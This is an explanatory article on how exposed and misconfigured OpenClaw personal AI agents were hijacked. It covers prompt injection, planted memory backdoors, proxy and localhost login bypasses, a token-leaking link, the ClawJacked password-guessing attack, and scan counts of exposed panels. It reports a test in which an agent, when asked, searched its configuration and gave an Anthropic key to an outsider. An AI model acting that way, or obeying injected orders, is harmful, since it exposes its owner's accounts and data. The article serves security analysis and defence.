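# Hijacking of exposed and misconfigured personal AI agents

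## What a personal AI agent holds and what a hijacker gains

A personal AI agent is a program that an individual runs on their own computer or a rented server and that uses a language model to act on its own. It can return text like a chatbot, but it can also run commands, read and write files, operate a web browser and send messages from its owner's accounts. It needs the owner's logins and keys to do this, and it usually runs day and night. A hijacker is an outsider who gains the power to read the agent's secrets, give it orders, run code on its machine or change its standing instructions. Security researchers began to document the problem at scale in late January 2026, when they found many agents' control panels reachable from the public internet.

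Most of the record concerns OpenClaw, the most widely used open-source personal agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay, a weekend project to relay WhatsApp messages. He renamed it Clawdis in December and Clawdbot in early January, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's lawyers asked for a change, so the project became Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and OpenClaw three days later. Announcing the OpenClaw name on the project's blog, Steinberger reported over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub after two months, and 2 million visitors in one week. Stars measure interest rather than installations, but installations were also multiplying. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a post for the security firm Bitsight, Cruz saw each new name appear in internet scans within about a day, and found people still installing Moltbot after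 the project had dropped that name.

### The parts of one installation

An owner can put OpenClaw on an old laptop, a Mac Mini or a cheap rented server. Its central component is the gateway, a single process that stays running. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway holds all the messaging connections (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and others), and phones or other computers can join it as "nodes". A node lets the agent use that device's functions, such as its camera, screen recording or location. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on.

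The owner configures all this through the control panel, a web page that the gateway serves. Kilo's guide, *OpenClaw Control UI*, lists chat, messaging channels, active sessions, scheduled jobs and skills among the panel's functions.

The agent relies on a language model for its reasoning, normally one hosted by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The gateway sends text to that company along with an API key, a secret string that the company uses to bill the owner's account. The key and most of the other credentials are stored on the owner's disk. According to OpenClaw's security documentation as of May 2026, the WhatsApp login is in one file, the model keys are in another, and the Telegram and Slack tokens are in the main configuration or the system's environment settings. Nearly all of this is under one folder in the owner's home directory.

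The agent acts through tools. The most powerful is the shell, the host machine's command line. By default, OpenClaw runs the model's commands there without asking the owner first. The project's documentation describes this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. OpenClaw also offers a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm a bad command can do, but the owner has to turn it on. TechSpot reported that this was still the case in version 2.0, released in August 2026.

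Skills let the agent do new tasks. Each skill is a folder containing a description that helps the agent pick the right skill, written instructions for the task, and supporting material that may include scripts (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*). Owners install many skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace where attackers have planted malicious ones.

The agent also holds its own files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists one for operating rules, one for persona and tone, and one for the owner's preferences, all of which load at the start of every session. A long-term memory file loads only in the owner's private conversation, and a daily log collects the rest. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an account by a research group that runs several such agents, describes these plain text files as defining an agent's behavior, so a person can change that behavior without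 touching program code.

The last part is a timer, which OpenClaw called the heartbeat in the spring of 2026. By default, it woke the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, to check for anything that needed attention, with the help of a checklist file. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes its replacement, an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check" that keeps the 30-minute interval. Both timers make the agent act at times when nobody has written to it.

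### One request, and the ways in

Suppose the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to find the plumber's invoice in their email and put the due date in their calendar. The gateway checks the sender and accepts the message because it comes from the owner. A stranger would receive a short pairing code, and the agent would ignore their message until the owner approved the code. The gateway then combines the instruction files, the recent conversation and the new message into one long text, which it sends to the model provider using the owner's key. The model replies with a tool call to search the mailbox. OpenClaw runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The model reads the invoice, calls the calendar tool and drafts a confirmation, which the gateway delivers. OpenClaw keeps a transcript of the session on disk.

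An outsider can get in at almost every point along this path. The first is the gateway and its control panel, where anyone who can log in or bypass the login can act as the owner. The next is the check on senders. Some owners switch it off so that anyone can message the agent, or add the agent to a group chat with people they barely know. According to OpenClaw's documentation, most failures happen simply because someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked. A malicious skill enters earlier, at installation, and takes effect when a task uses it. Malware can also copy the credentials folder without interacting with the agent.

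Prompt injection, the least familiar way into an agent, is text placed where the agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an order. It is called indirect prompt injection when the text is in a web page, document or email that the agent fetches while working. It works because the model receives the owner's request and the fetched material as one stream of text. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with older attacks on databases, which programmers learned to stop by keeping code separate from data. Language models have no such separation. An email that looks like an invoice can contain an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to send a file somewhere, which the agent then follows using its normal tools and the owner's permissions.

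Prompt injection remains possible even when only the owner can message the agent, because the agent still reads text written by other people. OpenClaw labels outside content as untrusted before the model sees it. The project advises owners to use the strongest current models, which resist injection better than small or old ones, and suggests having a second agent without tools read untrusted material and pass on a summary. These measures reduce the risk, but the project describes prompt injection as unsolved.

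### Four degrees of hijack

How much an outsider gains depends on which of four levels of access they reach. Each level leaves different traces and requires different repairs.

An outsider who can read the agent's secrets can copy its keys, tokens, transcripts or memory files. A model key lets its holder run a language model at the owner's expense, and a messaging token may let them read or send messages from another machine. The transcripts can be as useful as the keys, because they record what the owner does, with whom, and on which accounts. The agent keeps working as before, so the owner would probably notice nothing on the machine itself. The first sign is likely to be a bill or a login alert from another service. Deleting the agent does not disable the copied keys and tokens, so the owner has to cancel every one it held.

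An outsider can give the agent orders through the control panel, through a messaging account that the gateway accepts, or through injected text. If the agent complies, the outsider can use whatever abilities it has: searching the mailbox, writing to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, or using websites where the browser is already logged in. Such orders also tend to expose secrets. Cruz tried this on Bitsight's own instance and first asked the agent for its configuration file, which did not contain the Anthropic key. On a second request, the agent ran a series of commands to search configuration files and environment settings, then handed over the key. The model can refuse orders like these, and a different model might have refused this one. An owner who reads the transcripts would see the exchange, and messages sent in their name may draw puzzled replies.

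With the default settings, a hijacker who can give the agent orders can easily go on to **run code on the host**, because the agent runs shell commands without approval. Once they can run programs directly, they no longer need the model to carry out their instructions, and their actions leave no trace in the agent's transcripts. They can reach everything the owner's user account can, including files unrelated to the agent, and can install ordinary malware that remains after the agent is gone. If the owner has paired a Mac with the gateway as a node, the gateway can run commands there too, so a break-in at a rented server can spread to a laptop at home. An attentive owner might notice an unfamiliar process or high processor use.

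An outsider can change the agent's standing instructions by adding a line to the operating rules or the memory file, installing a skill, or creating a scheduled job. Every later session then starts with the outsider's text in place, and the timer guarantees that there will be later sessions. Ying and colleagues call a planted memory a soft backdoor. An example is a remembered "preference" to run a certain script whenever a certain site comes up. Changing the password or updating the software does not remove the planted text. Moving to a new machine may not either, because OpenClaw recommends backing up these files and copying them across. Anyone who opens the file can see the change, but few owners reread their agent's instructions. Owners who keep the files under version control, as the project advises, could compare them with an earlier copy.

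OpenClaw has tried to stop the agent from changing some of its own lasting settings, but OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws, records a serious flaw in that protection. OpenClaw had listed the settings that an agent must not change, and the list was incomplete. Since version 2026.4.23, an agent may change only a few named settings, and the gateway rejects changes to any others. This protects the gateway's configuration but not the instruction and memory files, because the agent needs to write to its memory.

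Not every attacker goes through the four degrees in order. A thief with a stolen key stops at the first, an attack through a poisoned skill may begin at the third, and a login to the control panel gives all four at once.

### One trusted person per agent

This follows from OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, which sets one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or, in the wording of September 2026, a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who logs in to the gateway counts as that trusted operator. Session names only route messages and do not limit who may read what. Everyone who can message an agent shares the use of its tools. By then the project also offered named roles that restrict what each teammate can do, but it describes them as aids to collaboration and tells owners who need real separation to run separate gateways.

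This is a reasonable design for a personal assistant, because an owner does not want to prove their identity again for each calendar entry. A researcher named Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that greater access makes these agents both more interesting and more dangerous. But the design makes the gateway's login the only check unless the owner has added another. Someone who gets past it gets the email, as they would with a stolen email password, and also the messaging accounts, the files, the shell and the instruction files.

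The trust model also determines what the project counts as a vulnerability. The project usually closes reports that show only a successful prompt injection, with no bypass of a login, policy or sandbox. This is partly reasonable, since no patch would fix the underlying problem, but it means OpenClaw's published vulnerabilities leave out one of the main ways attackers hijack agents.

Steinberger defended the model in a later post on the OpenClaw blog, objecting to *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He complained that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, allowed broad shell access, used no sandbox, and then presented the results as what users get by default. He is right that the project warns against sharing one agent among adversaries. The rest of his objection is weaker, because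 the project's own documentation lists shell commands without approval and no sandbox as the defaults.

### What a botnet needs

A botnet is a large number of hijacked machines, or agents, that take orders from one operator. The operator needs a way to take over new members without spending hours on each. They also need a command channel, the route by which orders reach the members, that can survive attempts to block it. Finally, they need a profitable use for the botnet, such as sending spam, flooding websites with traffic or mining cryptocurrency.

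A method that hijacks one personal agent may work on many others, because thousands of people run the same program with similar settings. An agent already fetches outside text and wakes on a timer, so an order to check a certain page every half hour would resemble its ordinary work. It also holds things that a hacked router or camera does not, notably paid access to a language model and accounts that other people trust.

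None of this shows that anyone has built a botnet from hijacked agents, and the term is often used without enough evidence. Ying and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that poisoned skills from ClawHub were turning users' devices into botnets, but the passage identifies no operator or command channel. A skill can infect a thousand machines and profitably steal their passwords, but that is mass theft rather than a botnet unless the machines then wait for further orders.

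## January and February 2026: control panels open to outsiders

In late January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher at Dvuln, found hundreds of Clawdbot control panels on the public internet. MITRE, a US nonprofit that keeps several standard catalogues of attack techniques, dates the finding to January 25 in its set of case summaries, *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026).

PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* reproduces MITRE's longer record of the case. O'Reilly searched for the panel on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The panels he could access displayed the agent's configuration file, with the owner's credentials in plain text. Across several installations, he found Anthropic API keys, Telegram bot tokens, Slack credentials and links for adding a new device to a Signal account. He used the panel's chat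 to ask one agent for the contents of SOUL.md, its persona file, and the agent printed them.

According to MITRE, O'Reilly's chat messages also led to root access, meaning unlimited rights, inside the agent's container. A container is an isolated environment on a larger machine, so root access there falls short of control over the whole server. He could still read secrets, give orders and run code, which are three of the four degrees of hijack.

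According to the record, O'Reilly could have used the tokens to download the owners' private conversations and send messages in their names, but did neither. The record classes the case as an exercise. It is good evidence of what an intruder could reach, but it does not describe a theft.

"Hundreds" is also a count of panels that responded, many of which required a login. HackingPassion's blog post *openclaw moltbot clawdbot security nightmare* says O'Reilly found more than 1,800 panels. According to the post, eight had no login, 47 had a working one, and the rest fell somewhere in between, though these counts presumably cover only the panels he checked by hand. The security firm Bitdefender also reported that many installations were properly secured.

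### How a proxy made strangers look local

Whether the gateway trusted a connection depended partly on where the connection came from. A computer can reach itself at an address called localhost, or loopback, and traffic to that address never leaves the machine. The gateway automatically approved connections from localhost, on the assumption that they came from the owner or one of the owner's programs. That assumption is fairly safe on a laptop with nothing in front of the gateway.

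It fails behind a reverse proxy, a server that accepts web traffic and forwards it to another program. Suppose an owner runs the agent on a rented server and wants to open the control panel from their phone. They leave the gateway listening only to its own machine, which is the cautious setting, and install a common proxy such as nginx or Caddy on the same server. Then:

1. A stranger opens the server's public web address, and the proxy accepts the connection.
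2. The proxy opens its own connection to the gateway and passes the stranger's request along.
3. The gateway checks where this connection comes from. The proxy is on the same machine, so the answer is localhost.
4. The gateway treats the stranger as the owner.

Proxies normally attach a header, a line of extra information that gives the visitor's real address, but the vulnerable code used the proxy's address instead. Fogel and Cohen (2026) reconstructed this behavior from the project's source code in *Caught in the Wild*, written for the firm Pillar Security. Owners could avoid the problem by naming the proxy in a setting called trustedProxies, but they had to know the setting existed.

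The gateway also had no authentication by default. It required a password or a token (a long random string that serves the same purpose) only if the owner had set one.

O'Reilly reported the proxy fault, and the developers fixed it in the source code on January 26. The repaired gateway no longer treats a connection as local if it carries the header and the owner has not listed the proxy as trusted. According to Clawdbot's documentation, proxied connections would otherwise appear to come from localhost and be trusted automatically.

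The gateway needs a list of trusted proxies because visitors can forge the address in the header. OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, as it stood in October 2026, also tells owners to make the proxy overwrite any such header that arrives from outside. By then the gateway was stricter about proxies on its own machine. If the owner had set a password or token, it refused traffic from those proxies on login-protected routes until the owner had configured trustedProxies.

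The developers were already working on access control when O'Reilly found the panels. The code history that Fogel and Cohen traced shows that the developers closed another login bypass on January 13 and tightened the control panel's login on January 21. But the program had spread faster than the repairs. The January 26 changes probably did not reach most owners until January 30, because the last release before then appears to have been 2026.1.24-1.

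### Open ports and the default setting

Some owners exposed their agents through their own settings rather than the proxy fault. An owner can set the gateway to accept connections from other machines on its port, a numbered entrance for network traffic. If the server has a public address and the owner sets no password, anyone can get in. An update that corrects the proxy logic does not fix this, because the program is working as the owner configured it. The owner has to close the port or set a login.

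An owner can also open the port to outsiders without realizing it. Many people run the agent in Docker, a program for running containers, and "publish" the container's port to reach the panel. OpenClaw warns that traffic to published ports passes through Docker's own forwarding rules, so a server firewall rule written for ordinary traffic may not block outsiders.

Both routes were probably common. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security firm Hunt.io, found 47% of the panels it identified on the gateway's usual port and another 49% on the two standard web ports. The firm inferred from the second group that many owners used reverse proxies. The port alone doesn't indicate whether a panel let strangers in without a login.

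Security firms disagreed about whether OpenClaw's default settings opened the port to outsiders or owners had to open it themselves. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, based on a January 31 scan, describes the program as listening locally by default. SecurityScorecard, another firm that scans the internet, said OpenClaw automatically listened on every network interface, including the public one. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reported this claim and the firm's view that such a powerful tool should default to localhost.

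The project's own documents support Censys's account of the default for ordinary installations. Clawdbot's security guide for version 2026.1.21 listed opening the gateway to the local network, or running it without a login, among the faults to "fix immediately", which suggests that neither was the default. The security policy in OpenClaw's *docs* names loopback as the default and describes the web interface as intended for local use only. In December 2026, OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* still listed loopback as the default on regular machines.

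SecurityScorecard has a point about containers. A container has its own localhost, separate from the host machine's. With the early default, the gateway listened only inside the container, so an owner who published the port in Docker's usual way could not reach the panel. A Docker note in OpenClaw's documentation explained the problem, and the project's instructions included a start command that opened the gateway to the network. For Podman, an alternative to Docker, the launch script opened the gateway to the network by default until OpenClaw changed that default to loopback.

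The container default later changed, and by May 2026 OpenClaw's release notes for test version 2026.5.10-beta.5 mentioned a separate default for containers. According to the December documentation, a gateway that detects it is in a container listens on all interfaces unless the owner has chosen otherwise. It will not start that way without a login, and outsiders cannot reach it unless the owner publishes the port or the surrounding network allows it.

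SecurityScorecard was wrong about the ordinary installation in early 2026, though its description fits the Podman script at the time and containers in later versions. The firm was looking at machines already visible from the internet, where gateways open to the network are common, and may have mistaken this for the default.

### Login becomes mandatory

Starting with version 2026.1.29, the gateway required a token or password and refused connections if the owner had set neither, according to the release notes that OpenClaw (2026) published on January 30. The only exception was for Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network. The gateway could accept Tailscale's record of who was connecting instead of a password. The developers also removed the option to turn off logins from the setup screens.

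The release added another check against the proxy fault, using the site name that a browser includes in each request. If a connection came from localhost but the name was not local, the gateway now treated the connection as remote, unless a trusted proxy had supplied the visitor's details. For owners who updated, the release closed the fully open panels that O'Reilly had found and the route through an unlisted proxy.

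The release could not protect secrets that someone had already copied. It also left panels on the internet, now behind a login page. When Censys scanned a day later, most of the panels it saw required a token, though some of their owners may have set one before the update.

Mandatory login also did not limit what someone could access after logging in. Fogel and Cohen found that the gateway would send its whole configuration, including unmasked model keys and messaging tokens, to anyone who had logged in. They traced this behavior to the feature's first version and inferred that it was built on the assumption that anyone who had logged in was trustworthy, which is again the one-owner trust model.

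The login had gaps of its own for several more weeks:

- Until version 2026.2.2, someone connecting could skip the check on which device they were using by presenting a token that the gateway had not yet validated, a flaw that GitLab's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) records.
- Until 2026.2.12, the localhost fault survived in the entry point for BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage. The entry point accepted any request from localhost, so behind a proxy a stranger could get past its password and feed false messages to the agent, according to an advisory from GitLab.
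- Until 2026.2.21, the Tailscale exception applied more widely than the developers intended, and could let someone on a trusted network reach the gateway's ordinary web routes without a token or password. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32045* (2026) describes this one.

Each gap was narrower than the January fault. The BlueBubbles case is the most telling because the developers had fixed the same mistake at the main entry point more than two weeks earlier, but other code still trusted localhost.

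OpenClaw later restored the option to run without a login. A change recorded in its *Security* notes made the gateway generate and save a token when the owner had not configured one, but also let owners explicitly choose "none" for a gateway reachable only from its own machine. This did not bring back the January problem. The setup screens do not offer the choice, and according to documentation from late 2026, the gateway does not listen on a network without a login. When the login is off, the gateway also rejects connections that arrive through an unlisted proxy.

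### A link that leaked the token

Mandatory login made the token worth stealing, and researchers had already found a way to steal it. The flaw, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of software flaws, affected agents that had never been on the internet. Version 2026.1.29, the release that made login mandatory, also fixed the flaw. The fullest account is *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*, which the security company depthfirst published on February 1, 2026.

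The link that opened the control panel could set the address of the gateway the panel connected to. The panel saved this address without asking the owner, connected at once, and included the owner's stored token in its first message. An attacker could therefore write a link that opened the owner's control panel with the attacker's server as the gateway. When the owner clicked the link, the panel sent the token to the attacker.

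If the victim's gateway was reachable from the internet, the attacker could now log in. Most owners ran theirs on localhost, where an outsider could not use a stolen token directly. The researcher at depthfirst got around this by using the victim's browser.

Browsers normally limit how far a page from one site can interact with another site, but they do not apply this limit to WebSocket connections, the lasting two-way connections that the gateway uses. The program that receives such a connection is supposed to check which site it comes from, and OpenClaw's gateway did not. A script on a malicious page open in the owner's browser could therefore connect to the gateway on the same computer and present the stolen token.

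The token carried administrator rights, including the right to change the agent's safety settings. The researcher's script turned off the confirmation prompts for dangerous commands and told the agent to run commands directly on the host instead of in a container. Then it ran a harmless test command there. The whole sequence took milliseconds once the page was open. The sandbox itself had no flaw, and it made no difference, because anyone holding the token could switch it off. (depthfirst described confirmation prompts as the default at the time, whereas the project's documentation from May has commands running without approval. With this attack an owner would have been no better off with the prompts.)

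depthfirst's automated code-analysis system had flagged the handling of the link, and the researcher combined it with the missing check on WebSocket connections. Someone else had independently reported the same bug. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a copy of the catalogue entry, also links to an article by the security firm Ethiack, so the other finder probably worked there. The developers' repair was a confirmation window: the panel now asks the owner before it connects to a new gateway address. depthfirst advised owners to update, and to replace their tokens if they suspected a leak.

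GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. It confirms that the attack works even on a gateway that accepts connections only from its own machine, because the victim's browser makes the outgoing connection.

Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* describes this flaw, CVE-2026-25253, quite differently, as a web address on the gateway from which anyone could download the stored API keys without logging in. Neither depthfirst nor the official advisory mentions such an address. The article also treats Clawdbot and Moltbot as forks of OpenClaw (separate versions by other developers), but they are its earlier names.

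Hunt.io's description of the flaw as an open download address would mislead owners about their own risk, because it implies that a laptop nobody could reach from outside was safe. Any installation older than version 2026.1.29 was vulnerable, even on a home computer that was not exposed to the internet. The error also affects the firm's count of over 17,500 "vulnerable" installations, which is based on finding panels on the internet, because a public panel running 2026.1.29 did not have the flaw.

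### Guessing the password from a web page

The confirmation window stopped the panel from leaking its token, but web pages could still try to connect to the local gateway. Less than a month later, Oasis Security found a way in that needed no stolen token. Press reports called the attack ClawJacked. The firm published *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) on February 26.

In this scenario, a careful owner runs the gateway on a laptop, sets it to listen only on localhost and protects it with a password. When the owner opens a malicious page, or an ordinary one that an attacker has tampered with, a script on the page opens a WebSocket connection to the gateway and starts guessing passwords.

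OpenClaw limited how often someone could guess a password, but exempted localhost, so the gateway did not count, slow or log wrong guesses from there. Oasis Security made hundreds of guesses per second from a browser in its laboratory. The firm estimated that a script could try a list of common passwords in under a second and a large dictionary in minutes.

Besides the correct password, the gateway normally also requires the owner to approve each new device. But it automatically approved devices connecting from localhost, without notifying the owner. This gave the script administrator rights, so it could talk to the agent, copy the configuration, list the owner's other paired devices and read the logs. Oasis tested the full attack, starting from an unrelated website and ending in a conversation with the agent. It also warned that an attacker could have the agent search the owner's Slack history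 for keys, or run commands on a paired computer.

This was another form of the January mistake, in which a proxy made strangers look local by forwarding their traffic from the same machine as the agent. This time, the owner's browser made a stranger look local by running the stranger's script on that machine.

A malicious website could hijack OpenClaw through this flaw only if the owner used a password and opened the page, and the attacker then guessed the password. The official advisory, in GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), calls the flaw "serious, but conditional" and gives it a severity score of 7.5, lower than the score for the leaking link. Oasis's description of OpenClaw as "trivially vulnerable" to hijacking from any website is too strong. At hundreds of tries per second, a script can't guess a long random token or a good password. But people choose weak passwords, particularly for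 a program they believe only their own computer can reach. Neither Oasis nor the advisory estimates how many owners used a password instead of a token.

The developers released a fix in version 2026.2.25 within 24 hours of the report. Miggo's *GHSA jmmg jqc7 5qf4*, a copy of the developers' advisory, lists the changes. Earlier versions of the gateway checked which site a browser connection came from only if the connection identified itself as the control panel or its web chat. The gateway now checks in more cases. It also slows down wrong guesses from browsers, even on localhost. A web page other than the control panel can no longer register as a trusted device without the owner's approval.

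The developers continued to trust localhost connections from the owner's other programs. In the December documentation, the gateway still approves new devices from the same machine by default, though owners can turn this off. This simplifies the use of command-line tools and phone setup, and it does not help an outsider who controls only a web page. Malware already running on the computer could benefit from this, but it could usually read the credentials folder anyway.

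Neither depthfirst nor Oasis reported a victim. Both demonstrated their attacks on their own installations. For ClawJacked, the lack of reported victims is slightly weaker evidence that nobody was attacked, because an owner's logs would not have shown the failed guesses.

Owners who checked whether they were safe could easily get the wrong answer. Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Agents* gave ClawJacked the number CVE-2026-25253, which belongs to the leaking link. In March, the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WASOC) made a more consequential mistake. Its notice, *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), warned of malicious websites that could hijack a developer's agent, which matches Oasis's description of ClawJacked, but it listed six other CVE numbers and named only versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. Anyone running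 a version from 2026.1.29 to 2026.2.24 would have concluded from the notice that they didn't need to act, even though ClawJacked still worked on their machine.

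## How many agents were exposed and how many were attacked

In the most recent public count, from July 2026, the scanning firm Censys found more than 54,000 OpenClaw control panels on the public internet. Sabin (2026) reported the figure in the Axios article *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* and cautioned that it does not establish whether anyone could break into those panels.

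The number was higher in the spring. *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports earlier counts from the same Censys research. Censys saw two exposed panels six days after OpenClaw's first release with a control panel on January 5, and 85,478 by April 7. The count then fell by more than a third in about three months. Neither article explains the fall. Some owners may have corrected their settings, and others may have lost interest and stopped paying for a server.

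All of these figures count panels that answered a scan. There is far less evidence on how many of those panels had no login, how many an outsider could break into, and how many were broken into.

### The counts from January to July

Most press stories still repeat numbers from February. Censys, Hunt.io and Bitsight each published their own figures. SecurityScorecard's total kept rising while its researchers were working, so SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), Techzine and a text that HEAL Security reposted give different totals.

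Three other sources gave much larger totals. The first was *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026), written for the security firm Flare. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) cited a peak figure from SecurityScorecard and added its own count from Censys data. The third was a VentureBeat interview, reposted by Claw Times, in which Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks looked up a number on Censys.

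| Date in 2026 | Total | What the total covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Panels with "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot" in the page title | Censys |
| February 3 | about 17,500 | Panels with any of the three names in the page title | Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* |
| January 27 to February 8 | over 30,000 | Distinct instances on the default port, added up over daily scans | Cruz, for Bitsight |
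| By February 9 | 28,663 | Internet addresses with a control panel | SiliconANGLE, from SecurityScorecard |
| Early February | 40,214 | Instances with OpenClaw's icon, of which 23,505 had an active panel | Techzine, from SecurityScorecard |
| Undated, probably February | 42,900 | Internet addresses with a control panel | HEAL Security, from SecurityScorecard |
| February | 135,000 | Exposed instances at their supposed peak | CyberDesserts, from SecurityScorecard |
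| February 18 | over 312,000 | Machines with OpenClaw's default port open | Cheek, from Shodan |
| Late March | almost 500,000 | "Instances" in a live lookup | Claw Times, from Maor |
| March 31 | 63,070 | Live instances on four ports | CyberDesserts, from Censys data |
| April 7 | 85,478 | Exposed panels | Pogorelec, from Censys |
| July | over 54,000 | Exposed panels | Sabin, from Censys |

### Why the totals differ

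The simplest way for a scanner to recognize OpenClaw is by the page title in a machine's reply, which is the text a browser shows in its tab. On January 31, Censys searched only for the project's two earlier names, although the name had changed to OpenClaw the day before. Censys probably missed few panels as a result, because three days later Hunt.io found the new name on only 8.8% of the panels it identified.

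Searches can also identify a panel by the small icon beside its title. SecurityScorecard first searched by title and found 24,034 instances, then searched by icon and found 40,214. Some of the increase was real growth during the investigation and some came from the change of method, but the published figures do not separate the two. The firm also found the icon on many machines where it saw no active panel.

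The counts also depend on which ports were searched. Bitsight's daily scan covered only the default port, so it missed panels on the ordinary web ports, which made up about half of the panels Hunt.io found. CyberDesserts searched four of OpenClaw's own ports on March 31, and nearly everything it found was on the default port. Censys's own count a week later was about 22,000 higher, and panels on web ports could account for much of the difference.

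The number of addresses can also differ from the number of machines. SecurityScorecard found more instances than addresses, presumably because one server can run several agents or answer on several ports. Conversely, a total that accumulates over days can count a machine twice if its address changes.

Bitsight's 30,000 is such a running total, covering 13 days in which people were constantly starting and abandoning installations. A running total can far exceed the number exposed at any one time. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, is an example, and many of its users also leave it open to the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) counted 152,137 exposed endpoints over a year of daily scans, defining each as a distinct public address that gives the expected reply. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compares that total with a Shodan count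 of nearly 20,000 exposed at one time. The two figures come from different scanners, so accumulation may not explain the whole sevenfold difference, but it plainly explains much of it.

Scans can also pick up decoys and other false matches. In a preview of its annual report, Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses running AI tools. In the final report, it lowered that figure to 267,915 and also cut the starting figure for October 2025 by about a tenth. Censys did not explain the change, but it removed machines from its separate count of industrial control systems after deciding that they were probably not real devices, and it may have cleaned the AI count in the same way.

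Most of the 312,000 machines in Cheek's figure were probably not running OpenClaw. The figure came from a Shodan search for machines with port 18789 open, and an open port does not show which program is using it. Some machines answer on every port. Bitsight scanned the same port for OpenClaw itself and had found a total of just over 30,000 instances by February 8, ten days before the Shodan search. Growth can hardly explain the tenfold difference, because CyberDesserts found only 63,005 instances on that port at the end of March.

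Maor's half million is harder to explain because the much lower counts also came from Censys data. He said the total had been 230,000 a week earlier, but CyberDesserts got 63,070 from Censys data on March 31, and Censys itself reported 85,478 panels on April 7. Maor's search may have matched any record that mentioned OpenClaw, or counted the same machine many times. *ASTELD* (2026), an academic paper proposing a classification of AI agents, repeats the half million as the number of instances reported in "live checks" and adds that over 15,000 were directly exploitable, but offers no new measurement.

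CyberDesserts compared SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with its own count of 63,070 and concluded that exposure had fallen by 53% in six weeks, largely because of owners' repairs. The comparison is weak because the counts come from different firms and CyberDesserts's covers only four ports. Censys's figures do not rule out a peak in February, but the decline they show came after April 7.

CyberDesserts is more persuasive in arguing that any fall in the number of exposed agents would not necessarily mean fewer were vulnerable. When an owner closes a port, the agent disappears from the scan but keeps running with the same permissions, skills and exposure to prompt injection.

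### Mostly rented servers

Hunt.io looked up the networks behind 2,500 of the addresses it had found, and 98.6% of the addresses belonged to cloud and hosting companies. Another 20 belonged to ordinary internet providers, and 16 were on business connections. DigitalOcean had 35%, followed by Alibaba Cloud with 26% and Tencent with 12%. The firm did not explain how it chose the sample, but other scans also found large concentrations at cloud companies. About half of the instances in CyberDesserts's count were on the networks of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

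If Hunt.io's sample is at all typical, nearly all the exposed machines were cloud instances, although people commonly picture home computers. The SecurityScorecard text that HEAL Security reposted describes the machines as "often personal workstations or cloud instances".

The scans do not show how many people run OpenClaw at home, because a home router normally blocks connections that no device on the home network has requested. They also miss some rented servers. Censys warned that its figure for Alibaba, at least 30%, probably reflected which agents it could see, because many owners reportedly reached their agents through Cloudflare's tunnels without opening a port. The scans therefore describe owners who rented a server and left it reachable. The January and February attacks through a malicious link or web page could still reach an agent at home.

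An agent on a rented server can hold the same mailbox login and model key as one on a laptop, though the server may hold fewer personal files. The server may also hold other things worth stealing. CyberDesserts found database services on thousands of the exposed hosts, but the scan could not show whether the databases held real data.

### Reachable, unprotected, exploitable, hijacked

Tens of thousands of panels were reachable, but far fewer let a stranger in without a login. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent security, cites scans that found over 900 gateways without authentication in January. That figure may be unreliable, because the same passage wrongly attributes to OpenClaw two flaws in other programs, MCP Inspector and mcp-remote. Still, a small minority would fit Censys's observation that most panels asked for a token, and O'Reilly's finding of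 eight panels with no login. The release that made login mandatory should have reduced the number, but none of the later scans gives a separate figure for it.

When Cruz tested the gateway, it accepted the single letter "a" as a token. A scan from outside finds the same login page whether the token is one letter or forty random characters, so some of the panels that looked protected presumably had tokens that were easy to guess.

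SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution, meaning that an outsider could run programs on the machine. The firm appears to have inferred this from version numbers. Techzine lists three flaws that version 2026.1.29 repaired, and reports that most of the instances ran something older. What an attacker needs in order to use each flaw makes the total less alarming:

- CVE-2026-25253, the link that leaked the owner's token, works only if the owner opens a malicious link or page.
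- CVE-2026-25157 is in OpenClaw's Mac app and requires a malicious project path. It has little bearing on a Linux server in a data center.
- CVE-2026-24763 lets a command escape from the Docker sandbox, so the attacker must already have a way to get commands running inside it.

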